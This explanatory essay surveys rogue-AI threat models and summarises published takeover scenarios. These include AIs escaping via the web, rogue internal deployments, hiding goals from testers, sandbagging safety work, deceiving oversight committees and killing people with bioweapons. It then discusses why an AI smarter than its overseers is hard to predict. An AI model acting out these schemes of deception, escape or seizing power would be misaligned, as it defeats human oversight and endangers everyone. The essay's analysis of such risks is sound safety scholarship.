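# How a rogue AI with internet access might act, and why its route is hard to predict

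## What a rogue AI is and what internet access gives it

A rogue AI is an AI agent that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Worry about rogue AI is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts. In most versions of the worry, the AI runs on ordinary servers and reaches the world through the internet, so a newcomer might reasonably ask how a program with no body could do serious harm.

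People already do a great deal to one another without meeting. A manager can close a factory by email, and a thief can empty a bank account from another continent. An AI that can send that email or log in to that account can have the same effect, and AI agents can use both email and online accounts.

### How an AI agent works

An agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text or images and produces text. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and the file that holds them is called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, on one machine or a thousand. A company cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded, even if it switches off its own servers.

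A model on its own only answers prompts. An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, with tools that let it take actions such as running code or using websites. The difference is mostly in the software around the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and order a spare part for a dishwasher. The software gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a command, such as a search for the part number. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes a command to open a shop's page. If that shop has run out of the part, the model tries another shop.

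*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a loop of perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing the consequences until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop. The loop also distinguishes agents from fixed scripts, which do not change their behaviour when the results change (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026). These distinctions are less clear in commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of products in use at the end of 2025, includes only products that can change things in the world, rather than merely talk, and can do most tasks independently, though they may still need their user for critical decisions.

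An AI system's overseers are the people and organisations responsible for its behaviour. There are usually several, such as the company that trained the model, the business that built the agent and the user who typed the request, and they may want different things. They can limit an agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to restrict what it can reach. For instance, they may block internet access or let the agent open only some files.

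So far, the market has moved toward AIs that act, rather than AIs that stay in a sandbox and answer questions while people do the acting. Holden Karnofsky suggested something close to the sandboxed kind in 2011 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which ranks the routes and leaves the driving to the driver. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that people would not keep AIs as tools for long. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's trading decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast, so the better the algorithm gets, the more the firm gains by removing the human. Gwern also argued that acting makes an AI better at thinking, because a system that can choose what to look up or which experiment to run learns more from less data. He allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters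 might slow the change.

### What counts as rogue

A rogue AI does something its overseers did not want, and may do it very well, and they cannot readily stop it. This differs from misuse, where the agent does what its user wants and the user intends the harm, as when a fraudster gets an agent to write ten thousand scam emails. It also differs from ordinary malfunction, where an agent fails at its task, for example by inventing a legal citation or losing its way when an advertisement pops up. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under "malfunctions", next to fabricated facts and faulty code. That makes sense from a manufacturer's point of view, but it obscures an important difference, which is that ordinary malfunctions become less of a problem as agents become more competent, while loss of control may become more of one.

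The boundary between rogue AI and misuse is less clear. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free. This starts as misuse, but the AI becomes rogue once the person who gave the instruction can no longer withdraw it.

Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) called an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. An AI that killed most of humanity on its owner's orders would qualify, while an agent that escaped but could not hurt anyone would not. A test based on control would count only the escaped agent as rogue, and it is more useful for studying real events, most of which are small.

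"Loss of control" also has broader and narrower meanings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped human control for a weekend before engineers shut it down could meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one.

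### What a connection to the internet adds

Without leaving the room, a person with a laptop can write to strangers or call them, buy goods and have them delivered, sell her work, hire people and tell them what to do, publish under her own name or an invented one, and run software on rented computers. Most of the people who deal with her will never see her. An AI can do the same things in the published scenarios, which describe sequences of events as illustrations and not always as forecasts.

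In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" that has every interface available to a human working virtually: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people as well as take them. It works on its own for days or weeks at a time. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he strongly believes this is a year or two away, but his essay gives that timing only "a decent chance".

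Amodei considers the lack of a body the best objection to the idea that such an AI could take over the world. He replies that the AI could seize existing robots, including self-driving cars, or speed up the design of new ones. He adds that it may not need robots, since plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never physically met. This second reply is harder to dismiss because it depends only on how people already behave, while the robots may be too few or too easy to switch off. Bengio had similarly argued in 2023 that a system that writes convincingly and learns what moves its readers could do great damage solely by influencing their minds.

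"Internet access" covers very different situations. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) from permissions (what it has authority to do there). An agent might be able to read every public web page but have no authority to open an account or spend money. They also consider how critical the connected systems are. An agent with free use of a cloud computing platform can do things that a customer-service chatbot can't, even if both run on the same model.

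### What the scenarios assume

Internet access makes an AI agent dangerous only in combination with other factors. In *Will malign AI agents control the future?* (2023), the research group AI Impacts outlined the common argument that AI could take control. In this argument, AI systems have goals that differ from what humans want, and each system is more capable than a human at many valuable tasks, including making strategic decisions. Their superior performance then lets them take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering social and economic power.

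A system's "goal" is whatever outcome its behaviour steadily works toward. The word doesn't imply feelings or awareness. Training can instil the wrong goal without anybody noticing. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment.

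The agent in these scenarios must also be able to plan over long periods. Earning money, finding computers to run on and avoiding discovery all take many steps, and some will fail. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour cannot recover from a closed account or a helper who stops replying.

Bengio described several ways a rogue AI could arise. The simplest is that someone builds one on purpose, out of hatred or delusion, once the method is public. In other cases nobody intends harm. An AI given an acceptable goal may adopt a harmful subgoal in pursuing it. For example, a system told to fix the climate might come to treat people as the obstacle. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An AI might also discover how to tamper with its own reward, and then put keeping that reward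 above everything its designers had asked for. This would be an extreme form of reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Competition between companies and between armies also favours the more autonomous system in each round, whether or not anyone wants the end result. Bengio was writing when, by his own account, language models had "little or no agency". He relied on argument and on analogies, chiefly with corporations that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose.

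People who take the risk seriously disagree about how strong the case for it is. AI Impacts judged the risk substantial but found none of the arguments strongly compelling, partly because people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. Amodei thinks models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow aim with perfect consistency. He therefore rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but still calls it a real risk because some small share of odd behaviours may turn out to be both persistent and destructive. This premise is weaker than the one in the older argument, but the scenarios are just as possible under it.

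AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026 Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that in this incident a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, and says that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

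On long-term planning, Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, report that the best agents succeed 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. The panel's preliminary report, which the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin covered in July 2026, states that task complexity doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, two hours would become about seven to sixteen hours after a year, or one to two working days. The same report, as quoted by Rudaw, found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions.

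### Smarter, faster or more numerous

Amodei's description bundles together several advantages that an AI might have over its overseers, and they can come apart.

An agent working at ten times human speed can do 80 hours of work, or two working weeks, in an eight-hour night. At a hundred times human speed, it can do twenty weeks of work. Its overseers may wake to find the task finished. Yet a person could have taken each step, and can follow the steps afterwards with good records and enough time. Similarly, a million copies with the skill of a competent clerk can write to a million people in a morning, but any such clerk could have written any one of the letters. The distinction between numbers and skill is not perfectly clean because, as Bengio pointed out, copies can pool what each has learned, so having many copies may eventually make them more skilled.

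An AI can outperform people in one field without outperforming them in general. A chess program can beat every living player but can't do simple everyday tasks. Likewise, an agent could be better than its overseers at finding software flaws but still be easy for them to see through in a negotiation. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because the systems are very strong on some hard tasks and weak on others that look simple.

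Bengio calls an AI superintelligent if it is smarter than people in every area. Its overseers might not understand a move it made even if they could see every step. Amodei's "powerful AI" is slightly less capable. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but not all, and the physical world may still slow it down.

What an argument must prove differs greatly depending on which of these it is about. We need only assume a fast AI to claim that overseers would react too late, but to claim that they could not have thought of the AI's route, we must assume an AI that is better than they are, at least in the field the route involves.

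## Published scenarios, from first access to takeover

Several published scenarios follow a rogue AI from its first access to a takeover, after which AI systems rather than people hold decisive power over the future. Eight come up most often in the debate. Five are stories with invented companies and characters, and three are sketches within longer arguments. They differ on most of what happens along the way, including whether the AI needs to escape.

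### One mind and a new technology

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic book on catastrophes, describes one of the most repeated routes to takeover. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the first people to write about AI risk full-time. The AI in his scenario thinks about a million times faster than a person but has no body, so it looks for "rapid infrastructure", a way of changing the physical world on a large scale at its own speed. Yudkowsky suggests molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines, built atom by atom, that make more of themselves. The AI orders laboratory materials online and needs only one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into handling them. Yudkowsky guesses that all this takes about a week from the moment the AI can work out how proteins fold, and that people are then too slow to affect what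 happens. He calls the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and acknowledges that he might find a better way himself if he had as long to think as the AI, for which a week amounts to about 19,500 years of thinking. He wants engineers to assume that an AI can do anything, and to reject any design that would hurt people if it had that power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this kind of story into a general pattern with four phases in *Superintelligence* (2014). At first the AI depends on its programmers for every improvement. Then it becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it far surpasses them. In the third phase it prepares in secret, behaving as its programmers hope while it uses the internet and unwitting people to get what it needs. It acts openly only in the fourth, when resistance no longer matters. The second phase largely decides the outcome,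 because it gives the AI what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, lists them: research on better AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and developing weapons. Bostrom meant the phases as an outline that many different plans would fit, and he repeated Yudkowsky's route as one example.

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story in which people, rather than an AI, take over the world. The Omegas, a secret team inside a large company, build an AI named Prometheus and keep it off the internet. They give it a stored copy of much of the web and release its work themselves. Prometheus first earns money from small online jobs that businesses normally pay people to do, then makes animated films, then designs products that the team sells through front companies. News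 channels follow, which win the public's trust before they start to shift its opinions. The Omegas end up running the world, mainly because nobody outside the team realizes that all these businesses have the same source. Tegmark later retells the story with Prometheus breaking out, in one version by manipulating one team member's feelings. He uses the story to open a discussion of which futures people would want.

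### Known methods and large numbers

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) starts with a researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, who launches a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. By chance, the experiment produces a far better model than anyone expected. One web page in its training data is a dialogue about "Clippy", an evil AI bent on making paperclips. The model notices that its own situation resembles Clippy's and begins doing what Clippy would do. It can get out because MoogleBook, which wants agents that can use any website, gives it live web access during training.

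Clippy first gains a rented server, then steals cryptocurrency. It spends several hundred million dollars on computing power, at $50 million an hour, and by the end of the weekend it has spread to about a billion devices. It considers earning money honestly but decides that would take too long. A few strangers help it for pay or by mistake, and it turns most other people against one another online. A government AI raises the alarm, but the staff who read the warning have no authority to shut anything down. They run the check again, and the same day Clippy destroys the computer running it. People cut off much of the internet too late, and Clippy kills them with nanomachines within the month. At every stage the outcome depends on how much computing power Clippy has. Gwern wrote the story to "help stretch your imagination" about how quickly this could happen with kinds of neural network that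 already existed.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI wins through the number of its copies rather than through luck or genius. Each copy can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely can do. He assumed that training the AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

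In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs first need a place where nobody can switch them off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies, recruited through promises, lies or threats, could buy the property and rent the servers, so that on paper everything would belong to people. The outcome depends on whether the AIs together end up with greater numbers and more resources than humans. Karnofsky also considers a world that builds very few AIs, which he finds risky for a different reason: a single escaped AI would have little competition for all the spare computers. To separate the question of whether AIs could win from whether they would try, he assumes that "for some weird reason" they all want to overthrow humanity and would work together. He calls the details speculative.

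### Inside the company

By 2025 the typical story took place inside an AI company. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* that February. His fictional company, OpenEye, trains a model named U3 that does most of the firm's research and reasons in a form the staff cannot read. U3 behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. Its first real gain is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents that runs on the company's own computers without the knowledge or permission of the people in charge. The deployment depends on staff who need U3's work and can no longer check it. Later U3 spreads outside the company, sets the United States and China against each other, and releases biological weapons, but it keeps a small number of people alive. Clymer says that the story is not a prediction and that he does not expect AI to advance so fast. He compares himself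 to a mechanic doing final checks before a space launch, whose job is to talk about what could go wrong.

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is much longer and dates almost every event. The fictional company OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents to do AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of the fourth, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain has a document that sets out how its AIs should behave, but its training rewards success at hard tasks, and the testers can check honesty only on narrow questions. Agent-4 learns to appear honest while pursuing other goals, such as continuing its research and gaining influence. An earlier model, Agent-2, could probably have escaped and copied itself to other people's servers. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because the company already gives it computing power, responsibility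 for security, and the job of designing its successor.

Other AIs and the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is holding back on safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

From there AI 2027 is mostly about politics. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins people over with good advice. It learns what would worry the committee and keeps the committee from seeing it. Senior officials come to rely on it for hours each day. In 2028 it persuades the US military that it must have new weapons because China is building them, and China's AI makes the matching argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones full of robot factories, where well-paid human workers follow the AI's instructions.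 The two AIs have different goals but would rather not fight each other, so they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI serves only the two of them. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories. According to AI 2027, the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control was probably December 2027, about two and a half years earlier.

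Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they describe "one of many possible futures". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though they thought it would more likely than not arrive later. They also wrote a second ending, in which the committee slows down and people stay in control.

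Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional company, Galvanic, trains a reasoning model named Sable, which has a lasting memory and gets better the more machines it runs on. Sable first gains a copy of itself outside Galvanic's control, then money, rented computers and human helpers, many of whom do not know what they are working for. For most of the story, it needs people to run power plants and make chips. After it releases a biological agent, the survivors give AI more and more computing power to find cures and do the work of the dead. Sable makes itself superintelligent only after this, and then it no longer needs people.

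On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the authors wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" case among the plausible ones, and kept trying to show how many options an escaped AI would have. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and skipped straight to superintelligence. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says they made Galvanic fairly careful so that readers would not attribute the disaster to a cynical view of AI companies. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

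### The accounts compared

In the table, "weakest step" means the step with the least support in the text, among those that have to go right for the AI.

| Account | One system or many | Fast or slow | Hidden or open | Role of the internet | Role of human allies | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One | About a week | Hidden until it has won | Ordering materials, finding a helper | One person, who may not understand the job | Getting from a crude first machine to nanotechnology |
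| Bostrom, 2014 | One | Slow start, then possibly very fast | Hidden, then open | More hardware and knowledge | Programmers at first, later unwitting helpers | Improving itself far beyond its programmers |
| Tegmark, 2017 | One, run by a team | Years | Hidden behind companies | A market for its products | The team does everything in the outside world | Keeping the secret as the businesses grow |
| Gwern, 2022 | One, then about a billion linked devices | Up to a month | Hidden for days, then open | Way out, source of money, and home | A few paid or fooled strangers | The nanomachines |
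| Karnofsky, 2022 | Hundreds of millions of copies | Not stated | Hidden until strong | Work, earnings and recruits | Owning property and renting servers | Getting all the copies to work together |
| Clymer, 2025 | Many copies of one model | About two years | Hidden, then open | Spreading beyond the company | Staff who cannot check its work | Hiding its aims through every test |
| AI 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies, later a deal with a rival AI | About three years | In full view, with its goals hidden | Small | Officials, executives and workers who trust it | Building a successor that shares its goals |
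| If Anyone Builds It | Many copies of one model | Slow, by the authors' standards | Hidden almost to the end | Way out, money and recruits | Paid or deceived helpers, then most of the economy | The jump to superintelligence |

### How the stories changed

In older accounts, the AIs win by inventing things. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI with nanotechnology would not need robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic pressure. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AIs have a robot army, control most of industry, and may blackmail officials.

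Technology is the obvious reason for the change. In 2008 nobody had an AI that could hold a decent conversation, so writers imagined a very intelligent mind and asked what the laws of physics would let it do. By 2025 companies were selling models to millions of people, running huge numbers of copies, and using them to write their own software, so writers could start from an existing product. Karnofsky's arithmetic reflects the same change, because it works only if an AI is very expensive to train and cheap to copy, as today's models are. Sable is only partly based on existing products, since some of its abilities had to be imagined. When the video channel AI in Context retold the story, it left out Sable's lasting memory and its gains from running on more machines. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* justifies these omissions on the grounds that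 more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

Escape has also become less important in newer stories. Gwern's Clippy is helpless until it gets out of MoogleBook. Agent-4 would be worse off on a stolen server, because it would give up the world's biggest datacenters and a staff that follows its suggestions. If the newer stories are right, blocking an AI's internet connection protects against Clippy but does little about Agent-5, which gets its power from people who ask for its advice. Internet access is still a concern, though, because it matters to Sable and U3.

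People also know more about the threat in the later stories. Nobody sees Yudkowsky's AI coming, and Bostrom's AI looks well behaved until it strikes. In *AI 2027*, the evidence reaches the front page of a newspaper, and the committee in charge reads it and carries on. Gwern's earlier story has a similar scene, in which the government AI's operators get a clear warning and decide to double-check. Better detection would have changed little in either case, because the operators needed permission to act on what they knew and the committee needed a reason to give up its lead.

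Later scenarios also have more rivals. The older stories usually have one AI that is far ahead of all others. *AI 2027* has an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, adds two more American companies that trail OpenBrain by only a month. The group made the change because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Rival AIs might keep one another in check, but Karnofsky had already argued that a balance of power among AIs does not help people if the AIs are willing to cooperate against them, as they do through a treaty in *AI 2027*. Such a treaty would be hard to arrange, though, because each AI has to trust a jointly built successor to look after its interests. *AI 2027* itself calls the handover tricky.

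The endings of these scenarios have changed much less than the beginnings. Newer writers fill the first half of the plot with things that office workers would recognize. But in scenarios from 2025, as in those from 2008, nearly everyone dies quickly from a biological weapon or a swarm of tiny machines.

It would also be a mistake to count the eight accounts as eight independent witnesses. Bostrom borrowed Yudkowsky's example, Karnofsky summarized Bostrom, Gwern's page links to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky wrote two of the eight himself. When they agree that an AI would want money and computers, this may be because the point is sound, or because they have all read each other. (AIs may have read them as well. The authors of *AI 2027* remark that plots from science fiction seem to find their way into real AI behaviour, which is how Clippy got the idea.)

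### The missing step

Critics often complain that these stories are detailed until they reach the decisive step. *For FAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about nanotechnology, objecting to "all the physics swept under the rug" and saying that this "sets off every crackpot alarm I have".

The main difficulty is that experiments take time. Thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction, and new laboratory techniques usually need years of failed attempts. An AI could replace some of those attempts with calculation, but nobody knows how many, and whether a week would be enough, as in Yudkowsky's story, depends on that number. His starting point has since partly come true. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, but nanotechnology did not quickly follow. This suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the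 steps after protein folding, which he says least about. It does not refute him, because AlphaFold is a narrow program that makes no plans of its own.

Other scenarios have similar gaps. Gwern spends pages on rented computers and online quarrels, then gives the nanomachines about a paragraph. Karnofsky writes that a large population of AIs could probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown", and he lists several ways, such as getting human allies to rent servers or fooling the company that runs the AIs. But a joint revolt also requires the AIs to coordinate without being caught, and he says he does not go into detail about how they would. *AI 2027* covers its biological weapons in a sentence or two, but that matters less because by 2030 the AI controls so much of the world that it could presumably have used something else. The main gap comes earlier, in late 2027, when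 Agent-4 has to make sure that Agent-5 will share its goals. Agent-4 takes a few weeks to solve this problem, which human researchers have never solved. The scenario includes a rough research plan, but the plan is mostly that the AI starts with very small models and its methods keep working on larger ones.

People who write these scenarios reply that they are showing what is possible, and that the particular route matters less than the number of routes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another. Karnofsky says he gives examples to stop people from counting on any one defence, such as switching off the servers. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the world could close some of the routes in their book. Governments could, for instance, make DNA laboratories check what they are asked to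 produce and greatly improve internet security. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to make the world only a little safer. There is also a more practical reason for vagueness: anyone who knew a working biological route would be wrong to publish it.

This reply is only partly convincing. A story can show that something is possible only if every step in it is possible, and a step left blank shows nothing either way. If the stories all leave out the same step, adding more of them does not help. So the reply works best for accounts that rely on ordinary means, since people already hire strangers online and officials already come to depend on good advisers. *AI 2027* says that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong for the later chapters, in which two governments hand their armies and factories to AI within about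 a year, but it is fair for the vote and the months of growing trust after it. The reply is weakest for Yudkowsky's 2008 route, where the decisive step is a technology that nobody has built.

Making a story easier to believe can make it less likely to come true, since every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they slowed Sable down partly because a faster story would have felt less plausible to readers, even though they think a faster one could well happen. *AI 2027* says that once its AIs are better than the best people at most things, predicting their actions is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It still offers a guess, because a story that stopped there and said only that the AI finds a way to win would have lost much of its value.

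## Why success can be easier to predict than the moves

The comparison with a much stronger chess player goes back to a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. He had in mind a more important sequel about the first human to get the same boost. When he tried writing something like it, the magazine editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character can't have a better idea than the best one its author can think of. An author can make a character look quick by spending a month on a reply the character gives in a second, or well informed by choosing the murderer before the detective starts work, but neither trick produces a plan the author couldn't think of.

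Anyone who writes a scenario about an AI smarter than people faces the same problem Vinge had with his sequel. Yudkowsky asked what people can still predict about such an AI, first in essays from 2008 and later in entries on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas.

### Naming the move means being able to play it

Vinge's principle holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do, in any field too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could make that move yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since you don't play that well, there must be positions in which you would predict the wrong move.

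You can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, and neither could its programmers, because it played better than they did. You may still predict most of them, and when only one move gives checkmate, any beginner can predict that Deep Blue will play it.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. His belief affects only his prediction of the result, which is that Kasparov will probably win. He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and trusts him to be good at it.

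His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at each junction, but he is confident enough of the destination to have bought a plane ticket. He would predict the same destination if the friend lived on the other side of town and took a completely different route.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure it will get what it wants. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* presents this as a middle position and rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Such confidence requires a vague prediction. "Kasparov wins" is compatible with an enormous number of final chess positions, so someone can predict it correctly without knowing where the pieces will stand.

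### The same example in numbers

Chess organizations rate players with the Elo system, which turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When a strong club player rated 2000 faces an engine rated 3500, the 1,500-point gap gives a power of ten of 3.75. The player's expected score is therefore about 0.0002, equivalent to one win in roughly 5,600 games. Nobody has played that many games to check, and the blogger titotal points out in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* that the formula is crude for gaps this large. But even if the player's true expected score were ten times higher, the engine would still be almost certain to win.

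Now suppose that the club player guesses each of the engine's moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is one half to the fortieth power, or about 9 in 10 trillion. Even a player who was right 90% of the time would predict all forty moves in only 1.5% of games, and one who wanted an even chance would have to be right more than 98% of the time. So the club player can be more than 99.9% sure who will win but have almost no chance of predicting the engine's full sequence of moves.

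The second calculation overstates the difficulty, since it treats the guesses as independent and counts anything but an exact match as a failure. Often two moves are about equally good, and it hardly matters which one the engine picks. A good player may also see that an attack on the king is coming without knowing which piece will lead it. A rough forecast is often enough for overseers too. A bank can check everyone's identity without knowing which customer a thief will impersonate. But such defences work only against the types of move that somebody has thought of.

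### A random player is just as hard to guess

A chess player can be hard to predict and still play badly. To show this, Yudkowsky imagines a second program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. If you think there is a 50% chance that Deep Blue will move its bishop, RandomBlue moves its bishop half the time. Your predictions for the two programs are therefore the same. If you are right half the time, your chance of predicting forty moves in a row is again 9 in 10 trillion. But you would expect to beat RandomBlue, because sooner or later it will pick a blunder that you had given a small probability.

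How badly RandomBlue plays depends on whose guesses it uses. If you know nothing about chess and give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, it is equally likely to play any of them. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested using Kasparov's guesses about his own moves instead, and expected that version to beat most people easily.

A surprising move also has different implications depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue estimates how likely each move is to lead to a win and plays the one with the highest estimate. If it plays a move you thought was poor, it must have rated that move above the one you expected, so you have probably missed something, and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a poor move chosen at random, so your position is better than you believed.

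Someone who sees an AI agent do something odd needs to know how capable it is before deciding how much to worry. An agent that deletes a file nobody mentioned may have lost track of its task, or it may have found a shortcut that its overseers hadn't noticed. Its record on similar work is a better guide to which of these happened than how odd the deletion looks.

### Thermostats, pinballs and maps

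Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought Yudkowsky was treating something ordinary as mysterious. One pointed out that we can't calculate the path of a pinball but know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks this makes gravity intelligent. Another gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many guests you have.

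It is easier to keep a pinball from its destination than a driver. The shape of the machine determines where the ball comes to rest, so if you cover the hole, it ends up somewhere else. A driver wants to reach a particular place and finds another road if you close one.

The thermostat is harder to dismiss because it does adjust to whatever happens. It shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps toward it, even when the system is far simpler than the person watching. But we can't predict the heating only because we lack information. With a good weather forecast and a guest list, we could say when it would switch on. The airport example is similar, since a passenger with a map and the traffic news could guess most of the turns. Chess is different because the weaker player can see the whole board, and so has all the information, but still can't find the move.

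Better records will help overseers who can't predict an agent because they don't know which files it has read. More records may not help at all if overseers already have the records but can't work out what a smarter agent would conclude from them. Vinge's principle is about this second problem, but much of the unpredictability of present-day agents probably comes from the first.

### What Yampolskiy proved

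Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

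This is Vinge's principle as a proof by contradiction, and like the principle, it rules out only predicting every decision. A person might still predict 99% of a superintelligence's decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. The proof also does not show that the decisions people miss will be the important ones. Nor does it rule out predicting results or what the system will be unable to do. For example, someone can safely forecast that a superintelligence will not exceed the speed of light without forecasting anything else about it.

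Someone can also predict a decision without being able to come up with it themselves. A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether we could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. We could, given an enormous amount of time, and an engineer with a second copy of the program could do it in minutes. Yudkowsky therefore adds the words "without machine aid". The engineer and the copy together can play as well as Deep Blue, so the principle still holds, but the engineer alone is no better at chess than before.

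Overseers can also usefully run a copy of an agent in a sandbox, give it a situation, and see what it does. However, the copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, and an agent on the internet soon encounters pages and people that nobody thought to include in the test. If the software picks among the model's possible outputs partly by chance, as is common, two copies may behave differently even with identical inputs. The proof doesn't cover any of this, because it is about what people can work out in their heads.

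### How much room a field leaves for skill

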